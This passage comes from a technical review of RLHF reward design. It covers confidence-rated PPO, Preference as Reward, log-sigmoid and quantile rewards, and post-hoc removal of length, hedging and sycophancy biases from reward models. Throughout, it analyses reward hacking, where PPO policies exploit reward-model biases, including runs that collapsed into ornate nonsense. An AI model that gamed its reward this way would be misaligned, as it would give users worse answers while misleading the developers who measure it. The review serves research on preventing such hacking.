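One possible explanation for the loss is a mismatch between training and testing. When every single-turn question in PPO carries the confidence prompt, the policy is trained to reply without a rating only in multi-turn conversations. An MT-Bench conversation opens with a single question and no request for a rating, a kind of opening the policy did not encounter during PPO. If the mismatch is responsible, the loss should be concentrated in the first turn, but Leng and colleagues publish only the average over both turns.

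The other possibility is that a policy that has learned to end its answers with "Confidence: 9" also does so in ordinary conversation, when nobody asked for a rating. A judge might mark the reply down for it. Counting the benchmark replies that contain a rating would show whether the policy does this.

An experiment could also test the diversity explanation by using many wordings of the confidence prompt while keeping its share at 100%. MT-Bench scores should recover if repetition is the problem, but stay low if asking for ratings is the problem. Repeating the system prompt doesn't change the users' questions, so the training data covers the same range of tasks at every share.

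### What the two benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark measures fluency separately. A judge gives one verdict on the whole reply, so better content can offset clumsy prose. Leng and colleagues also report only averages, so a gain in coding could mask a loss in story writing.

Arena-Hard's technical focus comes from how Li and colleagues selected its prompts. They had GPT-4 Turbo check prompts from a public chat site for seven qualities, including specificity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of the seven, along with all multi-turn conversations and non-English text. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored highly, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" was among those that scored low.

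The style of a reply also has a large effect on Arena-Hard scores. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the original, at 39.8 against 41.7. Leng and colleagues do not report the length of their policies' replies or whether they used this adjustment. Since asking for more detail raised the score by nine points, a modest change in length could produce the gaps of about one point between PPO variants, or hide a real loss of quality.

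The evidence is also limited for long texts. PPO training limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and neither benchmark is designed to test whether a policy can keep a long story or report coherent.

Surprisingly, the published tests measure confidence only on questions with an answer key. Nobody has reported whether the trained policies express more doubt in conversation when they give unreliable advice, or whether their confidence ratings match the quality of their conversational replies. A simple test would add the confidence prompt to MT-Bench and check whether the judge gives higher scores to the replies that the policies rate highly. The judge's score is an imperfect substitute for an answer key, but it is closer to the training signal than quiz accuracy, because PPO-M and PPO-C both learn from preferences rather than correctness.

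Matching plain PPO is also a good result only when plain PPO itself performs well. PPO improved on the SFT models in this study, but uncorrected PPO can collapse, as it did in the Preference as Reward experiment covered next.

### Variety after preference training

MT-Bench and Arena-Hard score one reply to each prompt, so they don't measure how much a policy's replies vary. A policy that gave every user the same story would lose no points if the story was good. In creative writing, brainstorming and role-play, variety matters as much as the quality of any one reply.

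Before PPO-M and PPO-C, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF produced less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning but generalised better to new kinds of input.

The training objective explains why variety tends to shrink. A weak drift penalty magnifies small differences in score between whole responses, just as it does between confidence ratings. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two stories, which the reward model scores at 2.00 and 2.05. With Llama3-8B's initial penalty coefficient of 0.01, the optimal policy is e^(0.05/0.01), or about 148, times as likely to write the second story as the first. With Mistral-7B's coefficient of 0.05, it is only 2.7 times as likely. A real run stops well before this optimum, but each update pushes in the same direction, and a difference of 0.05 may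 reflect only the reward model's preferences.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO and GRPO with its own method, which rewards variety. The comparison used three small Qwen models trained on role-play, where the model answers as a given character. The new method samples a group of responses to one prompt, and a judge compares them in pairs, in both orders. A response earns a positive reward if it wins in both orders and a negative reward if it loses in both. The method then adds a bonus for responses whose meaning is far from the group's average, measured with a sentence-embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as a list of numbers.

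To measure variety, Cao and colleagues clustered the responses by meaning and counted the clusters. They also scored how well the responses matched the character's style.

| Model | Measure | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Diversity-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Clusters | 3.28 | 1.54 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| | Style match | 4.04 | 4.71 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Clusters | 4.08 | 1.97 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
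| | Style match | 3.21 | 4.77 | 4.81 | 4.94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Clusters | 3.53 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 2.04 |
| | Style match | 3.38 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 4.97 |

PPO cut the number of clusters by slightly more than half in all three models while raising the style score. Judged by style alone, it would have seemed a clear success. Counting distinct word pairs would also have missed most of the drop in clusters. For the 3B model, the share of distinct pairs fell only from 0.67 to 0.61 under PPO.

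The diversity-aware method kept more variety than PPO or GRPO, but less than the untrained models had. Adding the diversity bonus raised the 3B model's average from 1.84 to 2.27 clusters but lowered its score on a separate measure of general response quality from 2.81 to 2.60. When Cao and colleagues kept the bonus but replaced the pairwise comparisons with an ordinary score for each response, the clusters rose to 7.67 and the style match dropped from 4.99 to 4.22. Variety is easy to produce if quality does not matter, so a high cluster count is not a sign of good writing.

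Some of the lost variety may have been undesirable, because the models were worse at staying in character before training, and out-of-character replies would form their own clusters. The study also covers one kind of task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so the size of the loss may differ in general conversation or in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Leng and colleagues trained.

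PPO-M and PPO-C probably reduce the variety of a policy's output about as much as plain PPO does, since they keep the same drift penalty and add no reward for variety. PPO-C could reduce it further on prompts that ask for confidence, because a rating of 9 multiplies the score gap between two responses by 1.8. In the example, that would raise the odds from 148 to 1 to about 8,100 to 1. An evaluator could check this by sampling a dozen replies per creative prompt from the SFT, PPO, PPO-M and PPO-C policies, then comparing the cluster counts alongside a judge's quality scores.

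## Centring and bounding the score: Preference as Reward

PPO-M and PPO-C both target stated confidence. Preference as Reward (PAR), the method that Fu and colleagues propose, targets reward hacking in general. PAR leaves the reward model unchanged and transforms its score in two steps. It subtracts the score of a reference response that the SFT model wrote for the same prompt, then applies a sigmoid to the difference. With M reference responses, PAR averages the results:

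reward = (1/M) × [σ(r − r₁) + σ(r − r₂) + … + σ(r − r_M)]

Here r is the score of the policy's response and r₁ to r_M are the scores of the references.

### The reward as a predicted preference

With one reference, PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate of the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge would prefer the policy's response to the reference. A centred score of 0 gives a reward of 0.50, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of 6 gives 0.998, so the first two points above the reference add 0.38 to the reward and the next four add only 0.12.

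With several references, PAR averages the probabilities rather than the reference scores. Suppose the policy's response scores 3 and two references score 0 and 4. The probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61. Comparing the response with the references' mean score of 2 would give 0.73. As M grows, the reward approaches the predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn SFT response. Averaged over prompts, it predicts the policy's win rate against the SFT model, the same metric Fu and colleagues use to evaluate the policy.

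Fu and colleagues used ten references by default, but the training curves were similar with any number from one to ten. With no reference, the win rate was much lower, probably because each prompt's arbitrary offset then determines where its responses fall on the sigmoid. If responses to one prompt typically score 0 and responses to another typically score 5, a small increase in score raises the reward about 38 times as much on the first prompt as on the second. PPO-C's running average would not correct this, because it is the same for every prompt.

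### Why large scores disturb the critic

Fu and colleagues base their argument for a bounded reward on the critic's squared error. If the critic predicts a return of 1 and the actual return is 9, the squared error is 64. Under PAR, an error in predicting the score cannot exceed 1.

The critic's target also moves during training. If the policy raises its typical score from 1 to 9, the critic has to raise its predictions by 8, and the advantages stay too high until it catches up. Under PAR, the typical reward starts near 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5.

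Fu and colleagues claim that large rewards make the policy updates too aggressive. This is less convincing for their own experiments, because their PPO implementation normalises the advantages, which removes their overall scale. Large scores could still do harm through the critic's errors or by outweighing the drift penalty.

The paper also contains a theorem that bounds the variance of the return. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount γ is below 1, the return cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so its variance cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, this expression is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The original version of the paper lists γ = 1.0 for its PPO runs. The 2026 revision lists 0.999, which gives a bound of one million, far too loose to explain anything about a reward that never exceeds 1.

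A much tighter bound is possible because PPO assigns the score only once, on the last token. The score therefore contributes between 0 and 1 to the return whatever the discount, so the variance of its contribution is at most 0.25. The drift penalties add some more variance, because the sigmoid does not limit them.

### The Gemma2-2B experiment

For their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with rated responses. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. Each PPO run made one pass through the prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the results. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with plain PPO and seven alternatives. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the win rates are AlpacaEval's length-controlled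 figures against the SFT model.

| Training | How it computes the reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No PPO | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Plain PPO | Raw score r | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Averaged reward models (WARM) | Score from a model that averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7 | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Separate length output (ODIN) | Score from a reward model trained to report length separately | 0.0 | 1.36 | 3,672 |
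| Penalised scores | Score from a reward model trained with a penalty on large scores | 0.0 | 1.45 | 1,868 |
| Mean-and-deviation scaling | (r − μ)/s | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipping | r, limited to the range from μ − s to μ + s | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Min-max scaling | Position of r between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile of SFT scores) | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
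| PAR | Average of σ(r − reference score) | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Plain PPO collapsed: the reward model's score kept rising, but the judge almost never preferred the policy's answers to the SFT model's. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the policy replied with ornate nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. A Llama3-8B policy answered a question about ethical leadership with a string of data-security jargon. The failure looked milder on a different dataset. When a user asked for salty things to put in oatmeal, the policy named some but went on to give advice on sleep, exercise and gratitude.

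Clipping failed because its limits rise with the policy's average reward. If μ is 2 and s is 1 early in training, no response can receive a reward above 3. Once the policy has raised its average to 8, the upper limit is 9 if s is still 1. Mean-and-deviation scaling sets no upper limit.

PAR came first on every quality measure, though its lead over min-max scaling is small. According to the paper's abstract, PAR's win rate is at least 5 points above competing approaches, but its lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points with length control and 4.4 without. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 2.3 points if their errors are independent. The lead could therefore be due to chance, especially with one training run per method. The 10-point lead over averaged reward models is less likely to be due to chance.

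Fu and colleagues trained with the three best methods for a second epoch to test whether their performance would last. Performance deteriorated with min-max scaling and averaged reward models, while PAR kept a high win rate.

### How far the collapse depends on the settings

Plain PPO's 0.1% win rate was measured at the end of the run. Fu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints during each run and also tested the one with the highest win rate on held-out prompts. Plain PPO's best checkpoint reached 70.5% on AlpacaEval and 4.94 on MT-Bench, almost the same as PAR at the end of its run. The best checkpoints of the seven alternatives ranged from 69.0% to 72.2%, with the log-sigmoid method highest. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance.

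PAR therefore makes it less important to stop training at the right moment. This is useful for open-ended text, where finding that moment requires people or another model to judge outputs repeatedly. A developer who already runs such checks would gain much less from PAR.

Fu and colleagues also made a collapse of plain PPO more likely by tuning their hyperparameters to keep the reward model's score growing, which suits a study of reward hacking. Their drift coefficient was 0.005. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, plain PPO improved both Llama3-8B, with an initial coefficient of 0.01, and Mistral-7B, with 0.05.

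In Fu and colleagues' tests, simpler remedies also worked to some extent. Raising plain PPO's drift coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and raised the win rate. Capping the score at a fixed value, such as 5, also helped. With a coefficient of 0.1, plain PPO reached about the same scores as PAR, but PAR had a consistently higher win rate.

The slope of the sigmoid may explain this. At a centred score of 0, an extra point of score raises PAR's reward by about 0.25, so PAR balances score against drift as plain PPO would with four times the drift coefficient. The slope shrinks as the score rises, so the equivalent coefficient grows. The table starts from a coefficient of 0.005.

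| Centred score | PAR reward | Reward per extra point | Equivalent coefficient in plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 2.0 |

PAR restrains the policy less than a fixed coefficient of 0.1 does until the response scores about 2.9 points above the reference, and more after that. This lets the policy learn freely at first and restrains it strongly only where the scores have become suspect.

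The same reasoning may explain why min-max scaling works. If scores have ranged from −5 to 5, the method divides every difference between scores by 10, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the drift coefficient by 10. This may help more than keeping the reward between 0 and 1. Comparing every method at its own best drift coefficient would show how much the shape of the reward adds.

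Fu and colleagues also tested the shape of the curve with a reward that was centred and bounded like PAR but rose slowly at first and faster later. The policy trained on it learned more slowly than with PAR and showed reward hacking late in training, so a bound alone is not enough. Several curves that rise quickly and then flatten, including steeper sigmoids and the hyperbolic tangent, performed about as well as PAR when applied to centred scores, so the exact formula seems to matter little.

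### Predicted preference and actual win rate

Because PAR's reward is a probability, an evaluator can check it against a judge's verdicts. Fu and colleagues compared the average predicted preference over the SFT model with the win rate that DeepSeek-V3 assigned at the same point in training. For the methods that only transform the score, the two figures agreed well at first, but once the predicted preference passed about 0.8, the win rate fell sharply while the prediction kept rising.

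The reward model was therefore reasonably calibrated, in the statistical sense, for responses like those the SFT model writes, but badly overconfident about those the policy produced later in PPO training. PAR slowed the policy's shift toward these later responses and so kept most of the agreement.

PAR still rewards the policy for going above 0.8, where the prediction was unreliable on average. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the reward by 0.3, and moving from there towards 1 can add another 0.2, so two-fifths of the available improvement lies in the unreliable range. Capping the reward at 0.8 would be an obvious experiment, and Fu and colleagues list the choice of upper bound as an open question.

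The three methods that alter the reward model showed no such agreement at any stage. Averaged reward models still produced the third-best policy, so a reward can train a good policy without predicting preferences accurately.

Because PAR keeps the reward model's ranking, a confident answer that receives an undeserved point still benefits from it. The sigmoid shrinks that benefit once the response scores well above the reference, but near the reference the point adds almost a quarter of the reward's range.

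### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Llama3-8B model and with the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. PAR kept a high win rate throughout the epoch with Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback and with Gemma2-2B on HH-RLHF. With Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF, its win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000, but reward hacking appeared towards the end.

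Fu and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid had come too close to its upper bound. Advantage normalisation could explain how this does harm, though they did not test this. When nearly every response earns between 0.99 and 1, the differences in reward are tiny, and the critic's errors may be larger than these differences. Normalisation then scales up both, so PPO makes full-sized updates based mostly on noise.

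Under GRPO, PAR was only slightly better than the raw score, and only late in training. GRPO's own normalisation makes centring on a single reference redundant and cancels much of the effect of the bound:

| Centred scores in the group | GRPO advantages from raw scores | GRPO advantages after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.54, −0.20, 0.66, 1.08 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.64, 0.05, 0.68, 0.91 |

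In the second group, the sigmoid leaves a difference of less than 0.01 between the best and worst responses, but GRPO restores the advantages to their usual size. The sigmoid's only remaining effect comes from its curvature, which shrinks the gaps between the best responses. Min-max scaling has no curvature, and under GRPO its training curve was close to that of the raw score.

The PAR transformation has no effect in online DPO, because the reward model is used only to pick which of two sampled responses becomes the chosen one, and PAR with shared references never reverses their ranking.

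### The log-sigmoid reward

PAR closely resembles an earlier proposal by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They started from a goal and derived the reward that achieves it. Call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The aligned policy should write responses in proportion to their probability under the SFT model multiplied by their probability of being good, with an exponent that controls the strength of this weighting. The best policy under a drift penalty has probabilities proportional to the SFT model's probabilities times e^(reward/η). The two expressions match when

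reward = log σ(r − r_ref).

In their example, one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With η = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by only 1.01. The smaller change is safer because a reward model is unlikely to distinguish two such responses reliably.

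The log-sigmoid and PAR have nearly the same slope above the reference but differ below it. A response 4 points below the reference gains 0.98 from an extra point under the log-sigmoid and only 0.02 under PAR. The log-sigmoid therefore gives a strong incentive to improve the worst answers, while PAR gives almost none for small improvements to them. But log-sigmoid rewards have no lower bound, so a very bad response can still give the critic a large error.

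Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM-2 model with PPO. For helpfulness, they set the reference at an estimated 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores for each prompt, and for harmlessness they used refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. Under two separate judges, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw score at every distance from the SFT model. The policy also formatted answers as lists less often and told users to consult a professional less often, both habits that the reward models favoured. This matters for open-ended text, where such habits can replace an actual answer.

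Neither half of the transformation improved performance alone. Centring left performance unchanged, as theory predicts, because it does not alter the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference led to worse performance than using raw scores.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the log-sigmoid policy reached the highest peak among the listed alternatives and then fell below the SFT model on AlpacaEval. This result may conflict less with Wang and colleagues' than it appears to, because Wang and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the SFT model, while Fu and colleagues compared them at the end of an epoch. The higher reference may also have mattered, since it delays the point at which the reward flattens. No published run varies the reference and the lower bound separately.

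### Contrastive rewards

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the mean score of several SFT responses from the reward and applies no sigmoid. Human annotators, working with GPT-4, compared a Llama 7B policy trained this way with plain PPO on about 100 helpfulness prompts. With five SFT responses per prompt, the contrastive policy won 48.0% of comparisons and lost 29.5%, a lead of 18.5 points. (The paper's main results give 58% and 35%, but the same figures appear for a different comparison on summarisation, which suggests a copying error.) The lead was 14.7 points with three SFT responses and 2.9 with one, but the standard error is nearly 9 points, so the trend is uncertain.

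On MT-Bench, a Mistral-7B version scored 6.90, against 6.88 for plain PPO and 6.83 before training. These gaps are far too small to interpret, and plain PPO did not collapse here either.

Centring alone helped, which is puzzling because Wang and colleagues found no benefit. A change in scaling may partly explain this. Shen and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation slowed learning, because the deviation kept growing and the rewards shrank. They replaced this division by multiplying the centred reward by the ratio of the raw score's running mean to the centred score's running mean. If the plain PPO run kept the original division, some of the improvement comes from removing it.

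The new factor is unstable at the start of training, when the policy is the SFT model and the mean centred score is therefore close to zero. With a mean raw score of 2, a mean centred score of 0.05 gives a factor of 40, and one of −0.05 gives −40. With a negative factor, the formula as written rewards the worse responses, so an implementation needs a safeguard against this.

### Quantiles under the starting model

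PAR depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Tripling every score makes the sigmoid flatten three times as early, even though the responses keep the same ranking. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *InfAlign* by using only ranks. For each training prompt, they sample 100 responses from the SFT model and score them in advance. The reward for a new response is the fraction of those 100 that it outscores, with ties counted as half.

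The formula is PAR's with a step function in place of the sigmoid. A reference that scores slightly lower than the response counts as a full win, while PAR would count it as little more than half. A response that outscores all 100 references gets a reward of 1, and raising its score further does not increase the reward. This cap removes the direct incentive to push scores to extremes, but the reward also cannot reflect any real improvement beyond the best SFT response.

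Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves these quantiles unchanged. The quantiles of the SFT model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, apart from ties and sampling error. Raw scores lack this even spread. When Balashankar and colleagues plotted them against ranks for ten prompts, most curves clearly departed from it, each by a different amount.

The researchers used the quantiles as the reward in PPO on a PaLM-2 model and measured win rates with a larger reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the policy balanced win rate and drift better than plain PPO and three published alternatives did. On summaries of Reddit posts, it matched the best of those methods. It also performed about as well as GRPO. The larger reward model agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, and no people judged the text directly.

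The main drawback of using quantiles is the amount of sampling required. PAR worked with one reference per prompt, but a quantile based on one reference can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Even with 100 samples per prompt, the guarantee in the paper allows an error of up to 0.14 at 95% confidence. Drawing that many for each of the 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts would mean generating and scoring 3.3 million responses before PPO begins.

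## Removing length and hedging biases from a finished reward model

PAR cannot correct the ranking of a response that the reward model places too high because it is long, or too low because it admits doubt. Two other methods can change the ranking without retraining the model. One takes each response's score and subtracts the typical score for responses of the same length. The other removes a pattern linked to length or hedging from the model's internal activations.

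### Subtracting the typical score for a length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they score a large set of responses and fit a smooth curve of score against length in characters. The corrected score is

r_corrected(x) = r(x) − r̂(|x|),

where |x| is the length of the response and r̂(|x|) is the height of the curve at that length.

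The curve comes from locally weighted regression. For each length, the method takes the nearest third of the data, fits a straight line with more weight on closer points, and uses the line's value at that length. A response at distance d has weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where D is the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood. The weight falls to 0.67 halfway to the edge and to 0 at the edge. The method then refits the curve three times with less weight on outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

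Suppose an answer of 1,800 characters scores 2.4 and an answer of 600 characters to the same prompt scores 2.0. If the curve's value is 1.9 at the longer length and 1.1 at the shorter one, subtracting these values gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The shorter answer now scores higher, and its implied chance of being preferred rises from 40% to 60%. Multiplying the curve by a constant γ before subtracting it gives a partial correction. With γ = 0.5, the two answers tie at 1.45.

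### Results in ranking and DPO

Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models on RewardBench. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and the benchmark score rose by 2.9 points on average. RewardBench is an easy test for a length correction, because choosing the shorter response is right 60% of the time, and 90% of the time on its hardest chat questions. The average gain was largest at γ = 1.4, which goes beyond removing the correlation and makes the reward model favour short responses.

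Their DPO experiment is more informative about training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B each generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair. The table gives AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and the average reply length in characters after DPO.

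| Policy and reward model | Win rate, raw scores | Win rate, corrected scores | Length, raw scores | Length, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The gains of 7 to 10 points are large and appear in all four combinations. DPO lowered the policies' average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and the correction reduced that loss. But a length-controlled win rate adjusts in favor of shorter replies, so it is a weak test of whether those replies left out useful detail.

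Huang and colleagues did not test the corrected scores in PPO. DPO works from a fixed set of responses, so one curve fitted to them is enough. In PPO, the policy's response lengths and scores change throughout training, so a curve fitted at the start may describe later responses badly. Refitting the curve to every batch would keep it current, but would also subtract any real improvement that came with longer answers.

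### Length effects within and across prompts

The curve of reward against length pools responses to all prompts, while PPO learns mainly from differences between responses to the same prompt. The length trend across prompts can differ from the trend within a prompt, because the preference loss leaves the offset of each prompt's scores arbitrary. Suppose a reward model scores essays 3 points higher than replies to quick factual questions, for reasons unrelated to quality. Essays are longer, so the curve rises with length even if length has no effect on the scores of two essays written for the same prompt. Subtracting the curve would then create a bias against the longer essay.

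In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a result consistent with this. They sampled 64 answers per AlpacaEval prompt from a small Llama model and scored them with five reward models. When they pooled all prompts, the regression method cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, the correlation strengthened slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The number of reward models that favoured shorter answers to the same prompt rose from one to four after the correction. A simple repair would be to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve.

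### Projecting a direction out of the activations

Fein and colleagues' own method works inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, the activations h at the last token. The method assumes that a bias corresponds largely to one direction in the space of these activations. To find the direction for hedging, Fein and colleagues wrote the same answers in two forms, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" and "The answer is…". The direction is the difference between the average activations,

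p = (mean h of hedged answers − mean h of direct answers), scaled to length 1.

They then remove the part of each activation that lies along p:

h_corrected = h − α(p·h)p.

p·h measures how far the activation h extends along p, and α, usually 1, sets the strength of the correction. To correct several biases together, the method makes their directions perpendicular and removes each in turn.

In a toy reward model with two activations, the score is the second activation minus half the first. A direct answer has activations (−1, 2) and scores 2.5, while its hedged version has (2, 2) and scores 1.0. The two differ only in the first activation, so the direction p is (1, 0). Projecting it out turns both into (0, 2), and both score 2.0. In a real reward model, hedging also affects other directions, so some of the bias can remain.

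This method needs pairs of texts that differ in the unwanted feature and little else, but unlike the regression, it does not need a curve that relates scores to word counts.

### Length and hedging in five reward models

Three of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. For the length test, Fein and colleagues paired correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems, then had a language model rewrite each correct solution at almost three times its length. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

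| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and it appeared to do well on verbose solutions only because it favoured long text. The four newer models penalised verbosity. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this curation went too far. Projection closed most of the gap for three of the four, but only about a quarter of it for Skywork-Llama-8B.

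The hedging test evaluated five reward models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the model preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer more often than not. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged version won 63% of the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer was hedged.

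After the projection, the effect of the hedge on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The remaining preferences were also more sensible: a reward model still scored the direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, but in 18 of the 20 combinations it scored the hedged wording higher on questions it had got wrong. The general penalty on hedging had apparently hidden some information about which questions the reward model could answer.

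#### Confidence labels

Fein and colleagues also adapted Leng and colleagues' test of confidence ratings, replacing the numbers with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They attached each label to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. They measured the correlation between the highest-scoring label and whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first. A high correlation means that the reward model scores confident labels highest mainly on questions where it ranks the correct answer first. The projection removed one direction for each label.

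| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for both Skywork-Qwen models but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based ones. In the Llama-based models, the directions seem to contain useful information about certainty as well as the bias. Fein and colleagues say that the right α significantly improves every model, but Skywork-Llama-8B's gain, from 0.350 to 0.353, is well within its margin of error. A developer would need separate labelled questions to choose α, since a value that helps one reward model can make another much worse.

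### Ranking accuracy and the size of the scores

To check for side effects, Fein and colleagues ran the corrected reward models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Average accuracy was 70.1% before correction and 69.3% with the length, position, hedging and confidence projections combined. The position projection targets a preference for answers that appear at certain places in a list. Using a margin of 5 points, they conclude that the corrections do no significant harm. That margin is wide, because only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. However, the largest single loss outside DeBERTa was only 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

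Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO is also affected by how far apart they are. In one Skywork model, the hedging projection shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. If all score differences shrank in that proportion, PPO's best policy would change as if the drift coefficient had been multiplied by almost four. A PPO run with the corrected scores might show less reward hacking only because the policy moved less. A fair comparison would rescale the scores or retune the coefficient.

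### Biases that resisted correction

Projection worked poorly against sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five reward models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. On one dataset, projection cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of harmful agreement from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model had got wrong, projection also cut its rate of agreement with a correct suggestion from 57% to 17%. The removed direction represents agreement with the user in general, whether the user is right or wrong.

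All five reward models also preferred the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response was of one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the response's reward score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one pairing. They class this bias as too complex for a linear fix, but their evidence is mixed. A linear classifier detected style less reliably than length, yet removing one direction reduced the classifier's performance on style to close to chance, much as it did for length.

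### Evidence from selection, without a trained policy

Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores. Their closest test was best-of-64 selection, in which the reward model picks one of 64 sampled answers. On GSM8K, the length projection raised the average accuracy of the picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, picks made with the corrected scores had length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected picks of 51% to 54% for four reward models and 46% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

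Selection can only choose among answers that the starting model already writes, whereas PPO would keep pushing the policy towards any remaining bias. After Fein and colleagues removed one length direction from Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a linear classifier could still separate long from short solutions with an AUC of 0.77. A policy might learn to exploit the remaining length information, so these results do not establish how well the correction would work in PPO.

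### When length is a sign of quality

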